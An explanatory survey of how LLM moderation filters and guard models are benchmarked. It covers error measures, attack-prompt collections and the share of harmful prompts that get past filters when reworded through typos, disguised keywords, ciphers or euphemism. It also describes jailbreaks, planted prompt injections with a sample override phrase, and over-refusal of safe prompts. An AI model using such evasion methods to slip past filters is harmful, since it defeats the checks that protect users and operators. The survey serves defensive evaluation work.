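# Benchmarking the security of language models and the robustness of moderation filters to rewording

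## What moderation filters do and how their errors are counted

A moderation filter is software that reads what a person sends to a large language model (LLM), or what the model sends back, and decides whether to let it through. Companies that build products on language models, such as chatbots, add these filters because the models' own training does not stop every harmful request. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes them as monitors outside the model, which a company can use without altering the model. Vendors also sell them separately, often as "LLM firewalls". Buyers compare filters by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with known correct verdicts. The meaning of a score depends on where the filter sits, what its developers trained it to catch, and which errors the score counts.

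### Where a filter sits and what it is made of

A filter can check the prompt before it reaches the model, the model's finished answer, or both. The model never receives a blocked prompt, and the filter can replace a blocked answer with a refusal. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a service that checks the prompt and then the answer, and advises customers to configure the two checks separately because prompts and answers carry different risks.

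*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveyed and tested filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. It found that the same filter adds more delay when it checks the model's answers than when it checks prompts, since it has to wait for the answer. However, checking answers can expose a disguised request that looks innocent, because the answer to it is often plainly harmful. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free filtering service, warns that a filter may also flag a refusal because the refusal discusses the harmful subject.

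A miss by the filter does not necessarily lead to harm. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the filter lets the exchange through and the model produces the harmful content.

The simplest filters are keyword rules, which block any text that matches a list of words or patterns. They take little computing power, and anyone can see why they blocked a text, but they do badly when its words are misleading. Fngi (2026), in *Day 2｜護欄不是內容審查*, a practitioner's post on building filters, gives the example of a programmer asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Choi and colleagues give the opposite example, a request for ways to hide a "haircut", the finance term for a risk-based cut in an asset's stated value. No word in the request looks dangerous, but answering it may help someone commit fraud.

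Small classifiers learn from labelled examples instead of following a list. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, which is tiny for language models. It outputs only the label "benign" or "malicious". It processes 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts.

A guard model is a language model trained to act as a filter, such as Meta's Llama Guard or IBM's Granite Guardian. Llama Guard, for instance, judges whether a text is unsafe and then names the category of harm. Some newer guard models write out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. In tests by Wang and colleagues, placing a reasoning guard model in front of the target cut the average success rate of attacks from 23.7% to 13.5%. This was the best result of any filter they tested, but the model was also among the slowest and used some of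 the most memory. Developers usually train guard models on a fixed set of categories, and *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that new categories then require retraining or relabelling.

A hosted moderation service may use any of these mechanisms, but it runs on the provider's servers. The customer sends text and receives a verdict or a set of scores. OpenAI warns that customers may need to recalibrate rules based on its scores when it upgrades the underlying model, so a benchmark result for a hosted service can go out of date even if the customer changes nothing. Many products combine several parts. According to *guardscope* (2026), LlamaFirewall combines a jailbreak detector, a check on whether an AI agent is keeping to its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code.

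### Harmful content and attacks on the system

Filters do two jobs that buyers easily confuse. The first is to catch harmful content, such as hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and instructions for crimes. The second is to catch attempts to take control of a model or switch off its restraints. These attacks include jailbreaks and prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. Microsoft's attack filter has a similar split, with one part that checks for users trying to get round the rules and another that checks for instructions a third party has hidden in a document, email or web page.

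An injection need not contain anything harmful. Fngi gives the example of an instruction to drop all earlier instructions and reply in French, which contains nothing that a classifier trained on hate and violence should flag. A blunt request for help with a crime is harmful but uses no tricks. Jailbreaks usually combine a trick with a harmful request, because their purpose is to obtain forbidden help, so a content filter may detect the request.

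Moderation filters built to catch harmful content can miss prompt injections. OpenAI's moderation service scores text in 13 categories, none of them for jailbreaks or injections. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran a small version of Llama Guard on a large set of prompt injections, and it caught 42% of them. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), a developer's account of its own injection filter, reports still worse results for larger guard models on another injection test. Llama Guard had an F1 (a combined score from 0 to 1, explained below) of about 0.06, and Granite Guardian had 0.32. The developer has an incentive to make rivals look bad, but it also reports that Llama Guard beat its product on five of six tests of general harm. That fits the explanation that the two were trained for different tasks.

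Even when a filter is trained for the right task, its error rates evidently depend heavily on the prompts used to test it. The Semalith developer found that Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly every attack on injection-heavy tests but also flagged 96% of the harmless requests in one collection. Shire and Kim found that it caught only 37% of injections and flagged 15% of harmless prompts, even though they had chosen those harmless prompts to be difficult.

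### The error measures

Each verdict on a labelled prompt has one of four outcomes. The filter can block a harmful prompt (a true alarm) or let it through (a miss), and it can block a harmless prompt (a false alarm) or let it through (a correct pass). The usual measures are ratios of the counts of these outcomes.

| Measure | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (false negative rate) | misses ÷ all harmful items | share of harmful items that get through |
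| Recall | true alarms ÷ all harmful items | share of harmful items caught; 1 minus the miss rate |
| False-alarm rate (false positive rate) | false alarms ÷ all harmless items | share of harmless items blocked |
| Precision | true alarms ÷ all alarms | share of alarms that are right |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | one number that is high only if both are high |

Shire and Kim wrote a set of keyword rules as a baseline. The rules raised no false alarms on the ordinary test prompts, which gave them a perfect precision of 1.0, but they caught only 3.5% of the injections, a recall of 0.035. A plain average of precision and recall would be 0.52, which would hide how many injections the rules missed, while F1 is only 0.07 because it stays low when either score is low. F1 does not count the harmless items that the filter correctly passed, so it does not directly measure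 how many of a company's ordinary users will have a prompt blocked.

Most filters compute a score for each text and block whatever scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Google offers three threshold settings and recommends against the most sensitive one for general harmful content because it blocks too much harmless text. A default threshold can miss most attacks and still block too many harmless inputs. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, a popular small classifier, caught 22.8% of attacks and blocked 3% of harmless inputs at its standard threshold of 0.5. The researchers doubted that any provider would accept blocking 3% of harmless inputs.

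Thresholds do not carry over from one filter to another. Shire and Kim trained the same classifier five times, changing only the random seed, and each time chose the threshold that gave the best F1. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, while F1 stayed close to 0.988. Some researchers therefore compare filters at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as the 1% in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026).

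AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so it doesn't depend on choosing one. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. But a company has to run its filter at a particular threshold, so *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) treats ranking and actual allow-or-block decisions as separate questions. The results can conflict. Of two classifiers that Shire and Kim trained, DeBERTa had a slightly higher AUC than DistilBERT, 0.998 against 0.997. When they counted only thresholds with false-alarm rates below 10%, the range a company would want, DistilBERT scored higher, 0.937 against 0.850.

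The false-alarm rate depends on which harmless prompts are in the test. DeBERTa blocked 1.2% of the ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of harmless prompts from public collections that touched on subjects such as security or the instructions given to AI models. Shire and Kim chose the second group to be hard, so the 31% rate can't be assumed to apply to a general chatbot. It may be closer than 1.2% to the actual rate for a company whose customers constantly ask about computer security.

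### Why most alarms can be wrong

Precision also changes with the proportion of harmful items in the traffic, even when the filter's behavior stays the same. For example, a filter might catch 95% of harmful prompts and block 1% of harmless ones. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, it raises 950 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms are right.

If the same filter runs on a live service that receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, it catches 95 of the harmful prompts but also blocks 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 999. Only 95 of the 1,094 prompts it flags are harmful, or about 9%, and its F1 falls from 0.97 to 0.16.

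The general formula follows from Bayes' rule. If *p* is the share of prompts that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *r p* ÷ (*r p* + *f* (1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, precision depends mainly on *f*. Raising the recall in the example to 100% would lift precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to a little under 0.1%.

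Shire and Kim did the same calculation for their DeBERTa classifier. With 90 harmless prompts for every 10 injections, precision was 0.893. At 99 to 1 it was 0.431, and at 999 to 1, the mix in the example above, it was 0.070. They call the last ratio realistic but did not measure it on live traffic, and a service under constant attack would receive a larger share of injections. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) applies the formula to a much larger model, GPT-4.1, as a judge of hidden manipulation in other models' answers, and finds that its precision falls sharply when only 5% of the answers are manipulative.

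How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If alarms go to human reviewers, the reviewers in the example spend more than nine-tenths of their time on false alarms. If the filter blocks prompts automatically, the relevant figure is the 1% of harmless prompts that it blocks, and whether that is tolerable depends on the business. Fngi remarks that if a loan-review assistant mistakes ordinary financial statements for a data leak, the business unit will demand the assistant's removal the next day.

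### Mutations and paraphrases

All these measures use test prompts with fixed wording. But people can phrase the same request in many ways, and a filter may have learned to recognize certain phrasings rather than their meaning. Researchers test for this by altering the prompts. A mutation changes the form of a prompt but is meant to keep its meaning, for example by using odd spelling, encoding the prompt in a cipher, translating it or wrapping it in computer formatting. A paraphrase is a mutation that says the same thing in other ordinary words.

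A filter that judges meaning should give both versions the same verdict, because what makes a request harmful is what it asks for. This makes for a convenient test. Nobody has to agree on where harm begins: if two prompts ask for the same thing and the filter blocks only one, it has made a mistake on one of them. (Consistency alone proves little, of course. A filter that lets everything through is perfectly consistent.)

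The test requires that the meaning survive the rewording. The kind of change also matters. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 filters on harmful prompts put into ciphers and encodings, and none performed well across prompts, reasoning and answers. PolyGuard-8B, which had caught 90% of harmful prompts in plain text, scored 43 percentage points below another filter on the encoded prompts. Such a failure is real, but it may show only that the filter cannot decode the text, which Google states its service does not try to do. A failure on a paraphrase in everyday language cannot be explained this way, because the filter has nothing to decode.

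Mutations can also cause false alarms. DeBERTa blocked 38% of the harmless prompts in Shire and Kim's difficult set overall. When Shire and Kim wrapped harmless prompts from that set in JSON, a common data format, it blocked 72%. When they instead added an official-sounding prefix in the style of an operator's instructions, it blocked 92%. The prefix is a doubtful case of mutation because it adds words that could change how a reader understands the prompt, and Shire and Kim advise the most caution with it.

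Instead of rewording a request, an attacker can leave it unchanged and add text designed to deceive the filter, such as a string of characters that a search program has found by trial and error. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that attackers can optimise prompts in this way against the specific filter a company has deployed. This takes effort and intent, whereas an ordinary user can accidentally write a paraphrase that a filter misses.

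One filter in the tests by Wang and colleagues flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, as it usually does to strings of gibberish. The filter stopped 38% of the attacks that used such strings and none of the other eight kinds, most of which use readable language. Paraphrases are meant to be readable, so they lack the improbable text that this kind of filter detects.

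## What the public collections of attack prompts test

Researchers who reword prompts to test a filter usually start from a public collection. Most of the well-known collections date from 2023 and 2024 and were designed mainly to test whether language models refuse harmful requests. They are only partly suited to testing whether a filter blocks those requests.

### How a collection is made

A collection starts with a list of harms. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 combine the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. Guided by this summary, they wrote requests that they judged to break laws or widely held norms. They then removed or altered requests that many people might make for good reasons, such as asking for code to encrypt files, which is useful to security developers as well as criminals. The remaining requests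 are clear-cut by design, so a good score on HarmBench is little evidence of how a filter handles borderline ones.

Labeling the prompts takes almost no extra work with this method, because every request was written to be harmful. Testing a model also requires a judge to decide whether the model complied. The judge may be a person, a set of keyword rules or another language model. Studies usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts that get a harmful answer. This rate is sensitive to details that papers often leave out. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the answer alone could change it by up to 30% under the keyword rules that earlier studies used, and they concluded that comparisons between those studies were close to meaningless.

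A filter that reads only prompts can be tested without a judge, because the researcher can compare its decision on each prompt with the label. But if a collection contains only harmful requests, the researcher can measure the filter's miss rate and not its false-alarm rate, so a filter that blocks everything gets a perfect score.

### Direct harmful requests

The simplest prompts are requests for something forbidden, made without disguise. If a filter misses one, either the filter did not recognize the subject or its policy allows it.

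Many later sets derive from AdvBench (2023). It contains 520 harmful requests and 574 harmful strings that a model should refuse to reproduce word for word, according to *UnifiedBench*, a 2026 paper by de Sá, de Senna and colleagues that merges three older collections. A language model without safety training wrote both the requests and the strings from a few handwritten examples. Mazeika and colleagues doubted that such requests capture much of the danger a model adds. One of them spent ten minutes with a search engine on each of 20 AdvBench requests and found answers to half of them.

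Of HarmBench's 510 requests, 200 are plain ones in the style of AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 refer to a passage of background material, and 110 refer to an image. De Sá and colleagues used only the 200 plain requests, while a Stanford project described below used 321, so two papers that report a HarmBench score may have tested different prompts.

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) contains 100 prompts written by hand, 20 for each of five areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. Half are questions and half are commands. Vidgen and colleagues offer the set as a first check and warn that a perfect result does not show that a model is safe.

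### Jailbreaks

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. For example, a request to plan a charity scam is paired with a question about businesses that have committed one. A filter that reacts to the topic will block both. The authors admit that some harmless requests are borderline and that companies might disagree about refusing them.

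None of the 200 requests in JailbreakBench is a jailbreak. The jailbreaks are in a separate archive, where researchers deposit the prompts they used to get a model to comply, along with the model's answers. A filter described as "tested on JailbreakBench" may therefore have been tested on plain requests or on disguised ones, which are a much harder test.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected jailbreaks that people were sharing. They took 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from the tags users had given them. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, more than the 512 that Meta's Prompt Guard 2 reads at a time. Most are wrappers into which the user inserts a request. They combined jailbreaks with forbidden questions to build a test set of 107,250 samples. They also tested three external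 filters against the jailbreaks. The best, OpenAI's moderation service, lowered the attack success rate by only 9 percentage points.

By late 2023 OpenAI had evidently added an undisclosed safeguard to ChatGPT, and the most effective jailbreaks succeeded 48% of the time. When the researchers reworded these jailbreaks, the rate rose to 52% with 1% of the words changed, 78% with 5% and 86% with 10%. This is early evidence that at least one commercial safeguard depended partly on exact wording. The jailbreaks are now old, and any filter trained since may have had them in its training data.

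### Prompt injections

Each item in an injection collection contains at least a user's task and some outside text in which an attacker has planted an instruction. In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023) built BIPIA, a set that covers five tasks: answering questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, and summarizing articles. They planted each instruction at the beginning, middle or end of a document.

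BIPIA's 86,250 test prompts combine 400 documents with 125 planted instructions in every permitted combination. Each instruction appears 690 times on average, so learning to recognize one of them gives a filter hundreds more correct verdicts. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method, combining 17 user tasks with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases.

InjecAgent tests agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a payment service. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a doctor, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent makes the booking. A data theft attack succeeds only if the agent both fetches the data and sends it to the attacker. The attacks succeeded 24% of the time against an agent running on GPT-4. The request to book an appointment is an attack only because it comes from a review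 instead of the user, so a filter that sees the sentence without its source can only guess whether it is an attack.

Scoring a filter on these sets is awkward because the result can depend on the model as well as the filter. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) ran its detector over BIPIA's documents, passed the documents it cleared to a model, and counted successful attacks as a share of all cases. One of the two models it used, Vicuna-7B, had followed only about 10% of the planted instructions in the original BIPIA tests, which used no detector.

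*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) still uses BIPIA. It scores the attacks with a language model that is instructed to count any influence from the planted instruction as a success and to lean towards "success" when in doubt. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) discusses BIPIA alongside Tensor Trust, which contains more than 563,000 attacks that people wrote while playing an online game, and a set from Nvidia with over a thousand agent scenarios.

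### Harmless prompts that look harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as a question about killing time at an airport. They cover ten types, including figures of speech, video games, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. The test also includes 200 unsafe prompts, made by slightly editing the safe ones, to catch models that agree to everything. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and another 22% in part. GPT-4 refused 6% outright. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were reacting to particular words.

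In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) argued that XSTest had become too easy, since newer models answered nearly all of it properly. Their replacement has 80,000 prompts, about 1,000 of them especially hard, plus 600 toxic prompts as a control. One language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each into harmless look-alikes. Three other models then voted on whether the results were harmless.

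By the paper's estimate, up to 1.8% of the accepted prompts, or about 1,400 of the 80,000, may still be harmful. These are probably overrepresented in the hard subset, which contains prompts that at least three leading models refused, because models have good reason to refuse harmful prompts. A filter's measured false-alarm rate on the hard subset is therefore likely to be somewhat too high.

The makers of all these sets aimed them at models that few people now use, but the sets are still used because later projects build on them. In *HELM Safety*, the Stanford project mentioned above, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues combined HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest with two other sets to create a common standard. Of the 24 prominent models they covered, they found full published results for only five on XSTest, three on HarmBench and two on SimpleSafetyTests. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic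 Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) still presents HarmBench as a standardized benchmark and recommends it for safety training.

### The same requests in twenty other forms

Most collections include each request in only one wording. In AdvBench, for instance, every request is a command. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) was designed to separate the effect of wording from the effect of subject. It contains ten requests for each of 44 topics, 440 in all, each phrased as a command. Each request also appears in 20 other forms, which adds 8,800 prompts. The forms include questions, slang, misspellings, technical terms, five other languages, five techniques of persuasion and four codes or ciphers.

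They ran the full set of forms on eight models. The table gives the share of requests with which three of them complied.

| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 30% | 35% | 67% |
| Question | 32% | 34% | 54% |
| Slang | 42% | 44% | 56% |
| Misspellings | 35% | 36% | 69% |
| Technical terms | 49% | 45% | 83% |
| French | 32% | 43% | 74% |
| Malayalam | 26% | 61% | 9% |
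| Logical appeal | 90% | 78% | 80% |
| Caesar cipher | 46% | 2% | 0% |

With 440 requests, a rate near 30% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so small differences here mean little. Technical terms, however, raised compliance by 8 to 19 points in all eight models. This result is the most informative about whether models respond to a request's meaning or its form, since a request in technical vocabulary still asks for the same thing.

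Persuasion had much larger effects, but it is a weaker test of robustness to rewording. A logical appeal adds an argument to the request, and another of the five techniques adds a false account of who is asking and why. A reader could reasonably respond to the added material, so these techniques don't count as paraphrasing.

A refusal rate mixes unwillingness with inability, so a more capable model can look less safe merely because it understands the request. Llama-3-70B and Mistral-7B look almost perfectly safe when the request is in a cipher, because they couldn't read it and produced nonsense, which counts as a refusal. Mistral's low figure for Malayalam has the same cause. GPT-4o could read some of the ciphers and complied more often than before.

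SORRY-Bench measures how models respond to prompts. It doesn't show whether a moderation filter in front of them would be less affected by rewording than the models are, although its prompts could be used to test this.

### Judges that score answers

Researchers disagree on what a judge should count as a successful attack. HarmBench counts a model's attempt to write malicious software even if the code doesn't work. Xie and colleagues count only content that would substantially help with the harmful purpose. The BIPIA judge described above counts any sign that the attack influenced the response.

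Judges also make mistakes. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 300 answers, then compared six automated judges with the experts' majority verdict. Keyword rules agreed with it 56% of the time, GPT-4 90% and Llama-3-70B 91%. The original Llama Guard, another of the six, missed 61% of the answers that the experts considered successful jailbreaks, while its successor, Llama Guard 2, missed 11%. Both are moderation filters, so this comparison is also a small test of filters that check answers.

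Llama Guard 2 did worse in SORRY-Bench. Xie and colleagues collected 7,040 human labels, used 2,640 to train judges and tested the judges on the other 4,400. They measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama Guard 2 scored 0.39 and HarmBench's judge 0.53. A small Mistral model reached 0.81, but only after training on the 2,640 labels. Llama Guard 2 was also built for a different task, detecting unsafe content, whereas the human labels recorded whether a model had complied.

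Accuracy can overstate how well a filter works when most of the answers it checks are safe. Vidgen and colleagues report that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, was 72% accurate on answers to SimpleSafetyTests. But people had marked only 20% of those answers as unsafe, so a filter that passed everything would have been 80% accurate. GPT-4, the best of the five filters they tried, was 89% accurate.

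Newer judges still give inconsistent results. *MultiBreak* (2026) scored the same tests with two recent guard models. For two target models, the attack success rates from the two guard models differed by about 30%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between judges and warns against treating any single judge's rate as the true one.

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded about 3,150 answers, and their totals for safe and unsafe answers differed by less than 2%. That is much closer than *MultiBreak* would suggest, although similar totals can hide disagreement about individual answers. One possible reason for the closer match is that both judges were general-purpose models.

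De Sá and colleagues examined the cases where a small Llama Guard model and human reviewers disagreed. They differed on 5 of 140 answers, and the model was more lenient in all five. These answers opened with a disclaimer or were framed as educational, then gave harmful content. The model seems to have responded to the framing rather than the content, which is the weakness that rewording tests are meant to find in filters.

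### Lists of harms that do not match

AdvBench has no categories, SimpleSafetyTests has 5, HarmBench 7, JailbreakBench 10 and SORRY-Bench 44. De Sá and colleagues (SBSeg 2026) sorted AdvBench, JailbreakBench and the 200 plain HarmBench requests into one list of seven categories. Two people read each AdvBench request and assigned it by hand. HarmBench's "general harm" requests were also reassigned one by one, because that category had no counterpart in the other collections. The new list omits JailbreakBench's "economic harm" and "government decision-making" categories. It groups copyright violations and sexual content with general illegal activity, because De Sá and colleagues thought all three tested the same kind of failure. Other researchers could defend a different scheme.

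After dropping 20 duplicates, they had 800 requests. They added ten of their own in a new category, "compliance", for requests that are generally harmless but outside a particular chatbot's job, such as asking a shop's assistant about competitors. They then tested two small models on ten requests from each category. Human reviewers found 7 bad answers out of 70 from each model, and in both cases 4 of the 7 were in the new category. Including that category therefore doubled the rate of bad answers from 5% to 10%.

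A filter's score also depends on the balance between categories. Xie and colleagues sorted ten earlier collections into their 44 topics and found almost three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. A filter that catches 90% of fraud requests and 30% of self-harm requests would score 75% on a set with three fraud requests for every one about self-harm, but 60% on a set divided evenly between the two.

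Some categories are not harms under some policies. In tests by Shen and colleagues, jailbreaks succeeded most often on the forbidden subjects of political lobbying and legal opinions. Xie and colleagues found that most models give legal advice without any jailbreak. If a benchmark lists legal advice as a harm, a filter designed to allow it will appear to miss attacks.

Researchers define the attacks differently. De Sá and colleagues follow the US standards agency NIST in treating a jailbreak as a form of prompt injection, while many researchers treat the two as separate attacks. A filter's score for "prompt injection" may therefore include jailbreaks in one paper but not in another.

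### Collections built for filters

Two newer collections test filters directly. In *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier benchmarks for relying on lists of harms that each organization made up for itself. They started from more than 150 published policies, including company codes of conduct, guidance from bar associations and the EU's AI Act. From these they extracted over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules in eight fields, such as finance, law and education. Language models without strong safety training then wrote examples that broke each rule, along with harmless examples on the same topics. The set has more than 100,000 items, some with added text meant to mislead a filter.

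Kang and colleagues ran 19 filters on it, and the results varied widely by field. Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.84 on cybersecurity and 0.05 on rules from the AI Act. IBM's smaller Granite Guardian model led on finance with 0.90 but scored only 0.64 on code. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none of the harmful finance items, probably because Microsoft built it to catch other things. A bank choosing a filter would learn more from the finance scores than from any overall average.

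Drawing the list of harms from real policies gives it a firmer basis but doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct. An item's label depends on the instruction given to the model that generated it, so the label will be wrong if the model didn't follow that instruction and no later check caught the error.

*CircleGuardBench* comes from White Circle, a company that sells moderation models. It has 17 categories and includes ordinary harmless prompts as well as jailbreaks, which language models produced by rewriting harmful requests until some got through. Three large models judged the answers, and the company removed every case on which they disagreed. This makes the labels cleaner but the test easier, because ambiguous cases are the hard ones for filters. White Circle combines accuracy and speed in one score, which affects the ranking. It released the leaderboard together with two of its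 own models, which it says beat several rivals.

Its announcement also includes a table comparing the categories that existing services cover. In the table, Llama Guard covers privacy violations, defamation and intellectual property, while OpenAI's moderation service covers none of them. No single list of harms can therefore be used to compare the two filters fairly on those subjects.

### Ten Llama models and the OWASP list

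A test from January 2026 shows how several of these problems can combine. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, lists the ten main vulnerabilities of applications built on language models. For *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) wrote ten attack prompts for each vulnerability and gave all 100 to ten models from Meta's Llama family.

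| Model | Kind | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | guard | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | standard | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | standard | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | standard | 54% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | guard | 33% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B-INT8 | guard | 28% |
| Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision | guard | 28% |
| Llama-Guard-2-8B | guard | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | standard | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | standard | 0% |

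Shahin and Alsmadi conclude that small specialized models often do better at security than large general ones, and that base models fail to detect threats. A base model has been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions.

The zeros are very weak evidence of how well the base models detect attacks. The researchers included the question "is this prompt safe or not?" with every prompt, but a base model isn't trained to answer questions. It may continue with another question or with more of the attack. The researchers cut each reply off after ten tokens and searched it for the word "unsafe". They counted any reply without that word as "safe", so a model that never gave a verdict got the same score as one that called every attack harmless.

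The high scores are just as hard to interpret. All 100 prompts were attacks, so a model that answered "unsafe" to everything would have scored 100%. Without harmless prompts for comparison, 76% could reflect good detection or a tendency to answer "unsafe" regardless of the prompt. The 73% for Llama-3.2-1B is further reason for doubt, because the model's name suggests that it was a base model too. Meta adds "Instruct" to the names of models with instruction training, and this name lacks it.

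The margin between the top two scores, 76% and 73%, also means little. With 100 prompts, a score of 76% is compatible with a true rate from about 66% to 84%.

The uncertainty is far greater within each category, where a single prompt changes the score by ten percentage points. A model that catches 7 out of 10 prompts could have a true rate between roughly 35% and 93%, and one that catches all 10 could still have a true rate of 70%. On misinformation, two of the models scored 90% and 100%, a difference of one prompt. Only very large gaps, such as 80% against 0% on attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions, are hard to explain by chance. Shahin and Alsmadi published category results for three standard models but none of the guard models, so readers can't tell from their table where the top-scoring filter was weak.

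The OWASP list also suits guard models poorly because it describes weaknesses of whole applications, including unsafe software components and runaway computing costs. Meta trained Llama Guard to recognize harmful content, and a request to load an unverified component contains none. This mismatch may explain some of the low scores, but not why the smallest guard model did so much better than larger models in the same family.

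*GuardSet-X* helps check whether Llama-Guard-3-1B is the best detector in its family, because its designers meant it to balance harmful and harmless items. The model caught between 44% and 53% of the harmful items in every field, and its F1 scores imply that only about half of its alarms were right, which is close to what random guessing would achieve. Kang and colleagues may have run the model in a way that did not suit it, but their results do not support ranking it first.

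## Fifteen guard models and altered spelling, coding and euphemism

SORRY-Bench put the same requests into twenty other forms to test whether language models would still refuse them. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran a similar test on 15 filters in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. Thirteen were guard models, including four of IBM's Granite Guardian models, several versions of Llama Guard and two sizes of Google's ShieldGemma. The other two were the same general-purpose Mistral model, prompted in two different ways to act as a filter.

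The harmful prompts were the 100 in SimpleSafetyTests, which are so blunt that even a mediocre filter should catch most of them. The researchers also applied the same automatic alterations to 100 safe prompts. Without the safe prompts, some of the results would have been badly misleading.

By February 2025, Llama Guard 3 8B (eight billion parameters) accounted for 56% of all guard-model downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. It missed only one of the 100 plain harmful prompts.

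### Four kinds of mutation

To add typos, a program picked out the keywords in each prompt and made one random error in each keyword, such as dropping a letter or replacing it with one from a neighboring key. Four variants each used one type of error, and a fifth mixed them.

The program made six disguised-keyword variants by respelling the same words in ways people use to get past social media moderators, such as spacing out the letters or swapping them for look-alike characters.

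Ciphers recode the whole prompt by a fixed rule, making it unreadable until decoded. The researchers used three well-known codes that most language models had probably seen in training.

Veiled expressions use euphemism, metaphor or ambiguity to imply a request. Bassani and Sanchez wrote these by hand, one for each harmful prompt, because they had found that published automatic methods often changed a prompt's meaning. If a rewrite made a request harmless, a researcher would wrongly count a guard model's correct decision to let it through as a miss. They also thought the language models of the time were poor at inventing convincing euphemisms.

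Writing by hand reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. According to the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2025) that accompanies the study, the researchers used no human annotators. They also withheld their test materials for safety reasons, so outsiders can't check whether each veiled request is still for the same thing. A veiled request differs from an ordinary paraphrase, covered in the next section, because it makes the harmful purpose less explicit.

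### How many harmful prompts got through

For seven of the models, the table gives the share of harmful prompts that each one missed. The second column shows the range over the five typo variants. In the third and fourth columns, a prompt counts as missed if at least one variant of that kind got past the filter.

| Model | Plain | One kind of typo | Best typo per prompt | Best disguise per prompt | Veiled |
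|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 6–13% | 20% | 32% | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3% | 11–23% | 44% | 50% | 34% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 17–33% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 15–34% | 47% | 64% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 34–43% | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 1–4% | 5% | 4% | 6% |

(For Llama Guard 3 8B's best disguise, the paper's text gives 30% and its results table 32%.)

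The eleven models outside the Granite Guardian family all got much worse when requests were veiled, missing between 21% and 51% of them. Against Llama Guard 3 8B, veiled language was also the most effective readable change per attempt. A single veiled version of each request got 32% of the requests through, compared with 22% for the best single disguise.

Twelve of the 15 guard models missed every harmful prompt in at least one of the three ciphers. As with the encoded prompts in *TRACE*, the filters probably couldn't decode the text. This matters when the model they protect can decode it.

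### Why the best of several variants looks so bad

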